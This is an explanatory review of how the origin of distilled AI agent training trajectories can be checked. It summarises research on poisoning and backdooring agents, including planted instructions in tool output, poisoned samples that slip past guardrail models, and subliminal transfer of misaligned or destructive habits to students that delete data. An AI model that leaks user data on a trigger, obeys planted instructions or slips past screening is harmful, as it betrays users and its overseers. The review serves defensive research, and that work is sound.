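# Verifying the provenance of agent training trajectories generated by other models

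## What is a distilled training trajectory, and what would verifying its origin mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software. It reads a task, calls a tool such as a database query or a shell command, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. Developers often train agents by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A capable model, the teacher, carries out many tasks, and the developers train a second, usually cheaper model, the student, to imitate the recorded runs. The record of one run, from the task to the end, is called a trajectory. These recordings increasingly replace human demonstrations, largely because paying people to do the tasks is expensive. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, puts the cost of one trajectory in a standard recipe for software tasks at about $0.52, or roughly $2,000 for 4,000.

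The student learns what the recordings contain, including things nobody meant to put there. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone changes training data, or whatever produces the data, so that the student learns something its trainer did not intend. One natural defence is to ask for the data's provenance, meaning what produced it, what inputs were used, and who handled it. A trajectory's provenance has many parts, since two or three models, several tools and at least one filter can all contribute to a single file.

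### How a run becomes training data

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, give a compact description of a run. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, made up of the task and everything it has seen and done so far. It picks an action $a_t$, and the environment answers with a new observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (e_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t)$$

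Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and $e_t$ is the state of the environment, of which the agent sees only the observation $o_t$. The environment is everything the agent acts on and reads from: websites, tools, files and simulated users. The sign $\sim$ stands for a draw that may be random, and it appears on both sides, so the same teacher given the same task twice often produces two different records. These differences can determine whether a run succeeds. *Divergent Paths* (2026) had three models attempt the same 200 customer-service tasks 50 times each, and on 123 of those tasks GPT-5-mini succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

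Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write the resulting trajectory $\tau$ as a list of $T$ pairs, each joining an observation to the action that the agent took on seeing it: $\tau = (o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)$. An invented one from an online shop might run like this:

| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop's rules, and a customer's request to return a kettle | Look up order 4471 |
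| 2 | The order record: one kettle, delivered nine days ago, paid by card | Confirm that the rules allow a return; ask where the refund should go |
| 3 | The customer's answer: back to the card | Call the return tool for the kettle, with a refund to the card |
| 4 | The tool's confirmation | Tell the customer when the money will arrive, and close the case |

Suppose a developer wants 4,000 trajectories of this sort to train a customer-service agent. She uses the teacher through an API, sending requests over the internet to a model that another company runs. Hiring people to play 4,000 customers would be impractical, so a second model plays the customer. Boisvert and colleagues built a very similar set for their experiments, with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and GPT-4o as the customer. They ran 500 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, ten times each and kept only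 the successful runs, which left 4,000 samples. Sets of this scale are ordinary; *WRIT* (2026) trained on 2,000 synthesised retail and airline trajectories, and NVIDIA (2026) lists a set of 12,455 telecom trajectories in the model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

The developer's program starts each run by drawing a task. The model simulating the customer gets its instructions (return the kettle, insist on the card), and the teacher gets a system prompt that sets out the shop's rules and the available tools. If the teacher calls a tool, the program runs it and returns the result; if the teacher writes a message, the customer model replies. The program saves all of this.

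A filter then determines which runs the student is trained on. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a τ-bench run succeeds if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and the agent's messages contain the required information, which a program checks by searching for the expected strings. This rule checks the outcome and very little of how the run reached it, so a run that processes the return correctly but also sends the customer's address to an outside server can pass.

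Many developers filter further. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared three filters on runs in a computer terminal in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, and got the best student models by dropping every run with fewer than five turns. *SKT* (2026), a recipe for teaching agents to follow written skill instructions, discards a failed run, retries the task and keeps the first run that passes. In the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), the model sees a worked demonstration while it generates its own data, and a "cheating filter" removes runs in which the model solved the task by reading the demonstration instead of using the tools.

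The surviving records are used to fine-tune the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's words more probable, given everything that came before them in the record. *SKT* trains the student to imitate the teacher's reasoning, tool calls and replies, with observations as context. The student therefore learns to pair observations with responses. A backdoor is such a pairing that an attacker has planted. Boisvert and colleagues define it as a policy that switches to malicious behaviour whenever a particular cue, the trigger, appears in the observation, and otherwise behaves normally. If even a small number of the 4,000 records pair a harmless-looking phrase in a tool's output with a call that leaks customer data, the student may learn that pairing too.

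### Where someone could interfere

The developer never sees the teacher's weights, only a model name in an API response. Whoever trained, fine-tuned or hosts the model could have given it a backdoor or a bias. Its flawed demonstrations would then be its genuine output, even if nobody tampered with them afterward.

The system prompt is easier to change, since one added sentence can shift how the teacher behaves in every run. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained students on synthetic agent data and found that both the prompts and the generating model affected which traits the students picked up. If someone alters the prompt after the request leaves the developer's machine, the saved trajectory may not contain the prompt the teacher received.

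A relay, a service that forwards requests to several providers behind one address, is well placed to do that, and many developers reach models through one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the relay ends the developer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange. From outside the relay, the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) assumes that a relay's operator can rewrite requests and responses, pick a different model, change the generation settings and report a false model name, none of which takes any skill beyond running the relay.

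An attacker can also interfere through the environment. The teacher receives a tool's output as an observation and may follow instructions planted in it, an attack known as prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues tried this with a logging tool that looked like part of the shop's compliance process. Its output included an instruction to send personal details to a remote server. In that scenario, the teacher generates the poisoned demonstration and the developer's own program saves it, so the attacker never touches the dataset.

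The simulated customer opens a similar route, because its messages are also observations and it has its own weights, prompt and possibly relay. It can distort the data even without an attacker. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulator with human users on τ-bench, kept the agent and scoring unchanged, and found that people and simulators behaved differently.

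The runs then pass through a filter, where someone can choose which genuine ones survive, and into storage, where anyone with write access can edit, add or delete records before training starts. Storage is probably the easiest of these places to protect, since a cryptographic fingerprint taken at collection will expose later edits. A bad tool or a bad teacher is a harder problem, because the record it leaves is accurate and will still match its fingerprint.

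### Origin, faithful generation and harmlessness

Calling a dataset "verified" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be useless for another.

- Origin: the named teacher and the named environment produced this record. For the 4,000 trajectories, the actions came from the model in the log, and the observations came from the shop's tools and the customer model.
- Faithful generation: the runs followed the stated procedure. The teacher had this system prompt and these settings, it ran 500 tasks ten times each, the developer kept every run that passed, and nobody swapped a record or selected by an undisclosed rule.
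- Harmlessness: training this student on this set will not teach it something the developer would reject.

Training data of verified origin can still be harmful, because someone can do damage only by choosing which records to keep. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues devised. It starts from existing preference data, in which each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer. A model scores every item with and without a hidden instruction, for instance to be extremely sycophantic, and the selector keeps the items where the instruction most increases the model's preference for the better answer. A student trained on the selected items shows more of the trait than one trained on a random subset. These were preference pairs, so applying the result to agent runs is an inference,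 but a contractor who generates 20,000 passing runs and delivers 4,000 has plenty of room to choose. A check of origin would pass every record, and only a check of faithful generation would cover how the records were selected.

Faithful generation doesn't guarantee unbiased data either. NVIDIA audited its own synthetic data and found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA does not suggest any tampering. The procedure ran as intended, and the teachers' slant ended up in the data. NVIDIA removed the affected trajectories with keyword and pattern filters, which is reasonable when a slant shows in the wording.

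Sometimes it doesn't show. In *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student picked up its teacher's trait from nothing but sequences of numbers, even after the researchers had rigorously removed references to the trait. They call this subliminal learning. It occurred only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behave alike, which has an awkward consequence: harmlessness is not a property of the dataset. The same 4,000 trajectories could be safe for one student and unsafe for another. (Effects from logit-linear selection do carry over between different models, so a change of student is no general cure.)

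Training data can also be good when the claim about its origin is false. If a relay secretly replaces the teacher with a weaker model, the student may still perform well, or even better than it would have with the original teacher. Raoof and colleagues generated training sets with five different teachers and found that GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of the five on the benchmarks, was the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9% across three benchmarks, compared with 18.2% for students of a compressed version of GLM 4.7.

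Logs, signatures and repeated runs can provide evidence of origin and faithful generation, since both are claims about the past. Harmlessness is harder to verify because it is a prediction about a student that may not exist yet. Knowing the data's history helps with that prediction, mainly by narrowing down what might be wrong and where to look, and the *Nature* paper argues that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. But data from a bad teacher is still bad, even if the record of its history is complete and truthful.

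### What developers disclose today

Disclosure of the generating models varies a great deal, sometimes within one document. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, released in August 2026, is among the more detailed, with long tables of synthetic datasets and a column for the models that generated them. In the entry for the 12,455 telecom trajectories, gpt-oss-120b is listed as the generator, but the seed data were older trajectories from DeepSeek V3.2, which makes that model an indirect teacher. Another entry lists nine models for a blend of 96,881 agentic and reasoning records, without dividing the records among them. For many datasets, including one on malicious code and agent security, the column holds only the word "Undisclosed". For a set of terminal tasks from the vendor Mercor, it reads "Undisclosed - purchased dataset". It is unclear from the card whether NVIDIA knows who the teacher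 was but can't publish it, or doesn't know.

OpenThoughts' *OpenThinkerAgent 32B*, the card for the model from Raoof and colleagues' project, is much shorter and in some ways more informative. It lists the exact compressed version of the teacher (GLM-4.7-AWQ), the program that ran it, the four task sources and the five-turn filter. The project has also published the data and the pipeline. With these, an outsider could at least try to repeat the procedure.

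Such disclosure is unusual among leading models. Raoof and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V4, whose weights are open but whose paper of more than 50 pages has only two paragraphs on the training data. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that there is little or no public information about the datasets behind many of the best reasoning models.

The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the template for this summary includes details of synthetic data generation. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes this as a "common minimal baseline". Like the model cards, these summaries are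 the developer's own account, so a developer whose relay had swapped the teacher would unknowingly name the wrong model.

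## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt an agent, and can filters catch it?

In an experiment with the retail trajectories described above, Boisvert and colleagues found that 100 poisoned trajectories in a set of 4,000 made a customer-service agent leak customer data on 97% of the test tasks where the trigger appeared. They study three routes for an attacker. A data provider can slip poisoned trajectories into a set that the developer buys or downloads (direct poisoning). A model publisher can release a base model that already has a backdoor, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. In what the paper calls environment poisoning, someone who controls a website or a tool can plant text for the teacher to read while it collects demonstrations.

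All of these attackers can work without seeing the developer's training run, but they need to know what the agent's observations look like and which actions its software accepts. That information is public for common agent frameworks.

The τ-bench experiments used Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters as students and tested them on 115 retail tasks that were not in the training set. The experiments on WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, used Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as students and tested them on 165 tasks. For direct poisoning on WebArena, the researchers started from a public set of about 45,000 steps, each pairing one web page with one action. A "sample" is a whole run on τ-bench but a single step on WebArena, so the sample counts below aren't directly comparable.

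In nearly all the experiments, the malicious action was to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server. Boisvert and colleagues report each student's task success rate, which is the share of tasks it completes, and its attack success rate, which is the share of tasks on which it sends data to the attacker's address.

### The dose

These are the results for direct poisoning of the 7B student:

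| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of the set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| τ-bench | 200 | 5% | 99.7% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | smallest dose with any effect |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-bench, 20 extra trajectories took the attack from almost never working to almost always working. Larger students were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about 99.7% of the time on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only 47% of the time on the 3B model. The choice of trigger also mattered. On WebArena, at a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger in ordinary prose succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length succeeded 8.4% of the time.

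Adding clean data may do little to protect a model from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of an attack on ordinary language models depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and tried to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the 13B model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the result. They left backdoors in agents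 to future work.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with a poisoned agent that makes the tool call the user wanted but also uploads the user's credentials in a second call when the system date falls in a chosen year. In 161 training runs of Qwen3-4B, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations separately. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, not their share of the data. But fewer than 750 poisoned examples never worked, even when they made up 49% of the data.

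That is a long way from 100. *SilentCall* required an attack success rate of at least 90%, and Boisvert and colleagues' student model met that bar with 100 samples, so the definition doesn't explain the gap. The gap may arise because Pallakonda and colleagues used a smaller model, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, or chose a less conspicuous trigger. Chance also matters. Near the threshold, four of their runs that differed only in the random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, and the training loss couldn't be used to tell these runs apart. The exact location of the step between 80 and 100 samples on τ-bench is therefore probably not very reliable.

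Poisoning an agent before fine-tuning seems to take far more poisoned examples. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned documents into the web text used for a model's initial training, then used clean data to turn the model into a command-line agent. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, their 4B agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one trigger and 10.5% with another. In a single training run with the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a tenth as many documents. "Near-constant" therefore means that adding clean data hardly changes the threshold, though it can still vary with the behaviour, trigger and training method.

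A developer with 4,000 trajectories doesn't know which threshold applies to her student, and it would be imprudent to assume the high one.

### When the teacher collects the poison itself

Environment poisoning, as with the logging tool described earlier, works only if the teacher model follows the planted text. If it does and then completes the customer's request, the saved run becomes an example of following that text.

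The effect of planted text depends on how the teacher responded to it. If the teacher ignored it, the record shows a correct action after the planted text, which teaches the agent to resist the attack. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a defence that deliberately creates such records by inserting malicious instructions into clean expert trajectories and keeping the expert's correct actions. A filter that deletes every record containing suspicious text would delete these too.

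On τ-bench, Boisvert and colleagues' compromised tool produced 200 poisoned samples out of 4,000. On WebArena, the teacher was a group of exploring agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. A second copy of the model inferred a goal that would explain each agent's actions, and a third scored how well the two matched and discarded poor matches. Despite this filtering, the final set of about 54,000 samples included 1,242 poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 100% on τ-bench and 91.65% on WebArena.

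The test showed the student the same planted text that had worked on the teacher, so the text might have worked on the student as prompt injection, without any training. Before fine-tuning, it worked on 17% of τ-bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Training on the contaminated set raised those rates by 83 and about 51 percentage points, respectively.

This comparison measures the effect of fine-tuning on the whole contaminated set, but not the effect of the poisoned records alone, because it includes no student fine-tuned on the same data without them. That control matters because fine-tuning also made the students much more capable agents, raising task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. A model that gets better at calling tools may also get better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. This seems unlikely to explain most of a rise from 17% to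 100%, but the experiment can't rule out that it explains some of it.

The planted text is also an explicit instruction, so this experiment shows a student becoming far more likely to obey a command it has seen before. The evidence that a harmless-looking phrase will make a student leak data comes from the direct-poisoning experiments.

### Why good scores are no reassurance

A success filter lets a leak through if the agent also completes the task, but it provides some protection against clumsier attacks. When Boisvert and colleagues changed the malicious action so that the agent left for an attacker's website, the attack still worked on 69% of tasks, but task success dropped to 5%, which any developer would notice.

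Replaying the actions doesn't help either if they really do achieve the goal. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on a robot-control model that replaces five of 500 demonstrations. All five had passed a success check and an independent replay. (Each demonstration supplies many training examples, so the dose is larger than five sounds.)

The student's own scores look good too. The 7B model completed 22.6% of retail tasks before fine-tuning and 35.4% after fine-tuning on the set with 5% poison. Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned students match clean ones, which slightly overstates the result, since a student fine-tuned on clean data reached 41.7%. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 2.6 points, so the difference could be noise. A developer who has only the poisoned set would see a 13-point improvement and have no clean-trained student to compare it with.

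Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Boisvert and colleagues tried this on the poisoned student, using 200 clean tasks and rewarding only task completion. After three passes through the tasks, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. This isn't surprising, because the trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training had no bad behaviour to discourage. The reward wouldn't have penalised a leak anyway.

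Clean reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor worse. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a habit of forwarding questions to an attacker's server, which they set up to return correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models forwarded questions at most 0.2% of the time. Clean reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kind of prompts it trained on, and to between 13% and 30% on others, because forwarding a question earned more reward than trying to answer it. For this to happen, the planted behaviour has to earn reward and be present often enough at the start. When Lai and colleagues started from a model with less poison, the same procedure amplified nothing. A dose that looks harmless after fine-tuning, like the 40 samples in the table, may become harmful if reinforcement learning follows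 and the behaviour helps the agent score.

### What the screening models caught

The obvious precaution is to have another model read the data first. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful or manipulative content. On the sets from environment poisoning, they flagged these shares of the poisoned and clean samples:

| Screening model | WebArena, poisoned | WebArena, clean | τ-bench, poisoned | τ-bench, clean |
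|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

Only AprielGuard's result on WebArena is good. GPT-OSS-Safeguard has the highest detection rate on τ-bench, but it also flags half of the clean data because it reacts to the addresses and card details that fill customer-service conversations. Boisvert and colleagues think that the planted instructions manipulate some of the screening models just as they manipulated the teacher. Direct poisoning, which has no such instructions, was hard to spot because the text contained little to object to. No model caught more than 8% of those samples on either benchmark.

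If a set contains $N$ poisoned samples and a screen catches a share $d$ of them, $N(1-d)$ are left. For the best screen on each benchmark:

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381 \qquad\qquad 200 \times (1 - 0.208) \approx 158$$

(The paper prints 372 for the first figure, which seems to be a slip.) On τ-bench, 158 is well above the 100 samples that gave 97% attack success. On WebArena, 381 falls between the 225 samples that had some effect and the 454 that had nearly full effect, so the screen might have weakened the attack considerably. Both comparisons use thresholds from direct poisoning, which used different planted text. Boisvert and colleagues did not check them by training students on the screened sets.

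Screening the τ-bench set this way would also discard about 1,900 of the 3,800 clean samples, if GPT-OSS-Safeguard flags 50.3% of them. The poisoned share of the remaining data would then rise from 5% to nearly 8%.

A filter must catch 80% of 200 poisoned samples to leave only 40, the dose that had no effect on τ-bench. If the attacker plants 1,000, it must catch 96%. The near-constant threshold hurts the defender here because the number of samples she can safely miss stays about the same while the attacker can add more. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about web text, where they think filters would need near-perfect recall.

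### Better filters

Guardrail models mostly check whether text is harmful, but the harm of a tool call that sends data somewhere depends on whether the task called for it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier rates each tool call. If it rates a call as critical, a second model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.

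The monitor was designed for agents in use, but it was tested on the conversations that had trained the poisoned models, so the test is also decent evidence about screening a dataset. Its main weakness is that every malicious call was the same command in a different conversation. The perfect detection rate therefore shows that the monitor reliably recognised one attack, but is little evidence of how many others it would recognise. False alarms also add up over a trajectory. If each legitimate call has a 1.73% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a run with ten calls has a 16% chance of at least one flag. Among 4,000 such trajectories, about 640 would need a second look, which is tedious but possible.

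A filter's instructions seem to matter more than its size. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard, another guardrail model, on 409 transcripts from their training run. It flagged 13, none of which contained a call to the attacker's server. A general-purpose model with an auditing prompt flagged 22, one of them correctly. The researchers think a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the calls to the attacker's server.

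Developers may be able to filter out some attacks with a simple rule instead of a model. No task in the retail set requires the agent to send customer data to an outside server, so rejecting every trajectory that calls an address not on an approved list would have removed the leaks in *Malice in Agentland*. This rule would miss trajectories in which the agent misuses an approved tool, such as by refunding the wrong card. Neither rules nor guardrails help against traits carried by data that look entirely clean.

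Another approach looks for poisoned samples using the student's training loss, which is lower when the model predicts a sample more accurately. Models tend to learn a backdoor faster than ordinary material, so poisoned samples often have a lower loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that most of the lowest-loss samples are poisoned, but that some clean ones score just as low and no fixed cut-off separates the two. It proposes training a model on the lowest-loss samples, so that it learns the backdoor especially well, and using that model to find the remaining poisoned samples. Agent trajectories may be harder to filter this way because they contain a lot of repetitive tool output and boilerplate, which a model also learns quickly.

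This unevenness is common in agent security. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 claims that a particular safeguard addresses a particular attack. Researchers had directly tested 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon.

### Removing a backdoor after training

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored base models on up to 5,000 clean samples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-bench and at 100% on WebArena, even though the clean WebArena samples came from the same source as the original training set. These were severe cases, because the researchers had created the base models with poison rates of 50% and 25%. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a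 detector that looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena samples.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers. They fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the known one away. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack's success rate was below 5% in 35 of the 40 reported results. In models with several backdoors at once, the first step erased only about 36% of them.

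These results are for one student model on one benchmark, and the backdoors were unusually conspicuous. Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to output a message that it had detected the trigger before acting, to measure recognition separately from the attack. A real attacker would leave that message out, and it isn't clear that a silent backdoor would be as easy to remove. The researchers could also count their successes because they knew every original trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can follow the same procedure but can't test whether it worked.

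## Can a manipulated teacher corrupt a student through data that look clean?

In the experiments above, every poisoned record contained something a better filter could have found, such as an attacker's address or a planted instruction. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against because the data may contain nothing a filter could find.

The *Nature* paper described earlier is by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves owls. They then have it continue lists of random numbers, which is an unrelated task, and discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without showing it the system prompt. After fine-tuning, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

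The size of the effect varies a lot. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had teachers write news summaries instead of number lists. A love of whales passed to the student almost completely, but a love of giraffes didn't pass at all. Dangerous traits can also pass to the student. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a misaligned teacher, and 29.55% of the student's valid answers were then misaligned. A relay may be able to plant such a trait by adding a single sentence to the teacher's prompt.

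### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the effect depends on a shared base model. Suppose that both models start with the weights $\theta_0$, and that someone then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$, for instance by fine-tuning it to love owls. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta\theta$:

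$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The second expression measures how far the step moves the student in the teacher's direction. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the shift changes the outputs at all. This holds whatever the input is about, whether number lists or a kettle return. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and a step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's need not move it along $\delta$.

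The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result: it determines the direction of the student's first step near the shared starting weights, but not of the many steps that follow. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but a teacher whose preference for owls comes only from its system prompt has the same weights the student starts with.

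Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the later steps in a small network. Their teacher learns to classify handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs stay untrained. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, but it classifies digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have taught it digits (the average cosine similarity was 0.0075), but the similarity was positive on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed toward learning digits, accuracy fell to 10%.

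Liu and colleagues found something similar in language models. They measured how strongly each number list favoured the teacher's trait, and this barely predicted the list's effect on one training step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the lists into groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. A record that contributes so little on its own is unlikely to look suspicious to a reader.

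### A teacher with a habit of deleting

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent's habits transfer to a student in the same way. To create the teacher, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion is the right answer, such as dealing with a spam account, which gave it a deletion bias of more than 80%. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. Each plan is a line or two of text that names a tool, and no tool runs, so these records are much simpler than the customer-service trajectories described earlier.

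A keyword filter with 25 patterns discarded every plan that mentioned destruction or named a destructive tool. A typical remaining plan uses the report tool to record the results of a load test. The student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, trained only on the remaining plans. Dang and colleagues then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and recorded whether its first real action was destructive or harmless. They repeated the pipeline with three random seeds and ran every task five times per seed, for 1,500 trials.

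Fine-tuning might make an agent more reckless whatever the data contain, so the researchers also trained two kinds of control student. The "random" control learned from a teacher trained on ordinary harmless tasks. The "format-matched" control learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the manipulated teacher, in the same format, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one.

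In a second test, the tools did run. The agent had up to eight turns and could look things up before acting. The researchers also counted the episodes in which it irreversibly destroyed something.

| Model | Single turn: destructive action first | Multi-turn: destructive action first | Multi-turn: something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
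| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Dang and colleagues think that the short plans teach any student to commit to an action immediately, and that some of those actions happen to be destructive. This would explain the good part of the single-turn effect that is unrelated to a preference for deletion. When agents could investigate first, the controls stayed close to the original model in their first actions, while the student of the biased teacher was 20 points above both. That gap is the paper's best evidence that the preference for deletion itself transferred.

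The format-matched control is biased, though, because its teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. Its students learned the same preference and chose a reversible action on 82.7% of tasks where deletion was correct. This probably widens the single-turn gap, which is 28.6 points against this control and 19.1 points against the random one.

The three students also differed widely, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues had a second language model audit the surviving plans, and it removed only one, a call to purge records, which the keywords had missed. The 8.8% student came out at 27.8% when retrained without that plan. Removing a destructive example is unlikely to make an agent more destructive, so the change mostly shows how much results vary by chance between runs. The direction of the effect is more dependable than its size. Across five pairings of Llama and Qwen models,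 12 of 15 students were above their baselines, and so was every student in further tests with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

When a Llama teacher trained three Qwen students, they averaged 25.5% against a baseline of 16.2%, and one scored only 3.6%. The paper has no control for this pair. The 9.3-point gain is smaller than the random control's 15.2-point gain over its own baseline, so it may not reflect the teacher's habit at all. A smaller test with shell commands is more worrying. The trait was a preference for `chmod` over other permission commands, and a Qwen student with a Llama teacher used `chmod` first on 45% of tasks, against 0% for the original Qwen model. But the test had only 20 tasks, and Dang and colleagues take the result as a sign that an effect exists without trusting its size.

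The most realistic test gave the weakest result. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the trait was a habit of giving every user full permissions on a file. The student changed permissions in 26 tasks, and its first change showed this habit in 2 of them. The original model's first change never did. Dang and colleagues say they can't distinguish this result from noise with only one run, and they base no claims on it.

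They also trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase was present. Depending on the seed, it did so on 18% to 64% of tasks with the trigger and on 6% to 12% without. Its students did not inherit the destructive behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about backdoors, but the behaviour was also weaker in this teacher to begin with. In *Phantom Transfer*, however, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted password-triggered behaviour with a modified form of subliminal learning. Their attack survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample.

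Explicitly forbidding destruction in the prompt still restrained the deletion-prone students, which destroyed something on 0 to 3% of tasks in nearly every condition and on 14.1% in the one exception.

### When the filter carries the signal

Dang and colleagues couldn't find what transmitted the habit to the student. The terse style of the plans doesn't explain it, since the control teachers wrote in the same style. The visible choice of tools doesn't explain it either, because the surviving plans used milder tools than the format-matched control's plans, and a student that copied them would have become more cautious.

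They suggest, among other things, that the filter itself supplies the signal. It removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teachers' plans in the three runs, but at most 3 of 400 plans from either control. It also removed every plan for some tasks, leaving only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 safe prompts with a plan in the training set.

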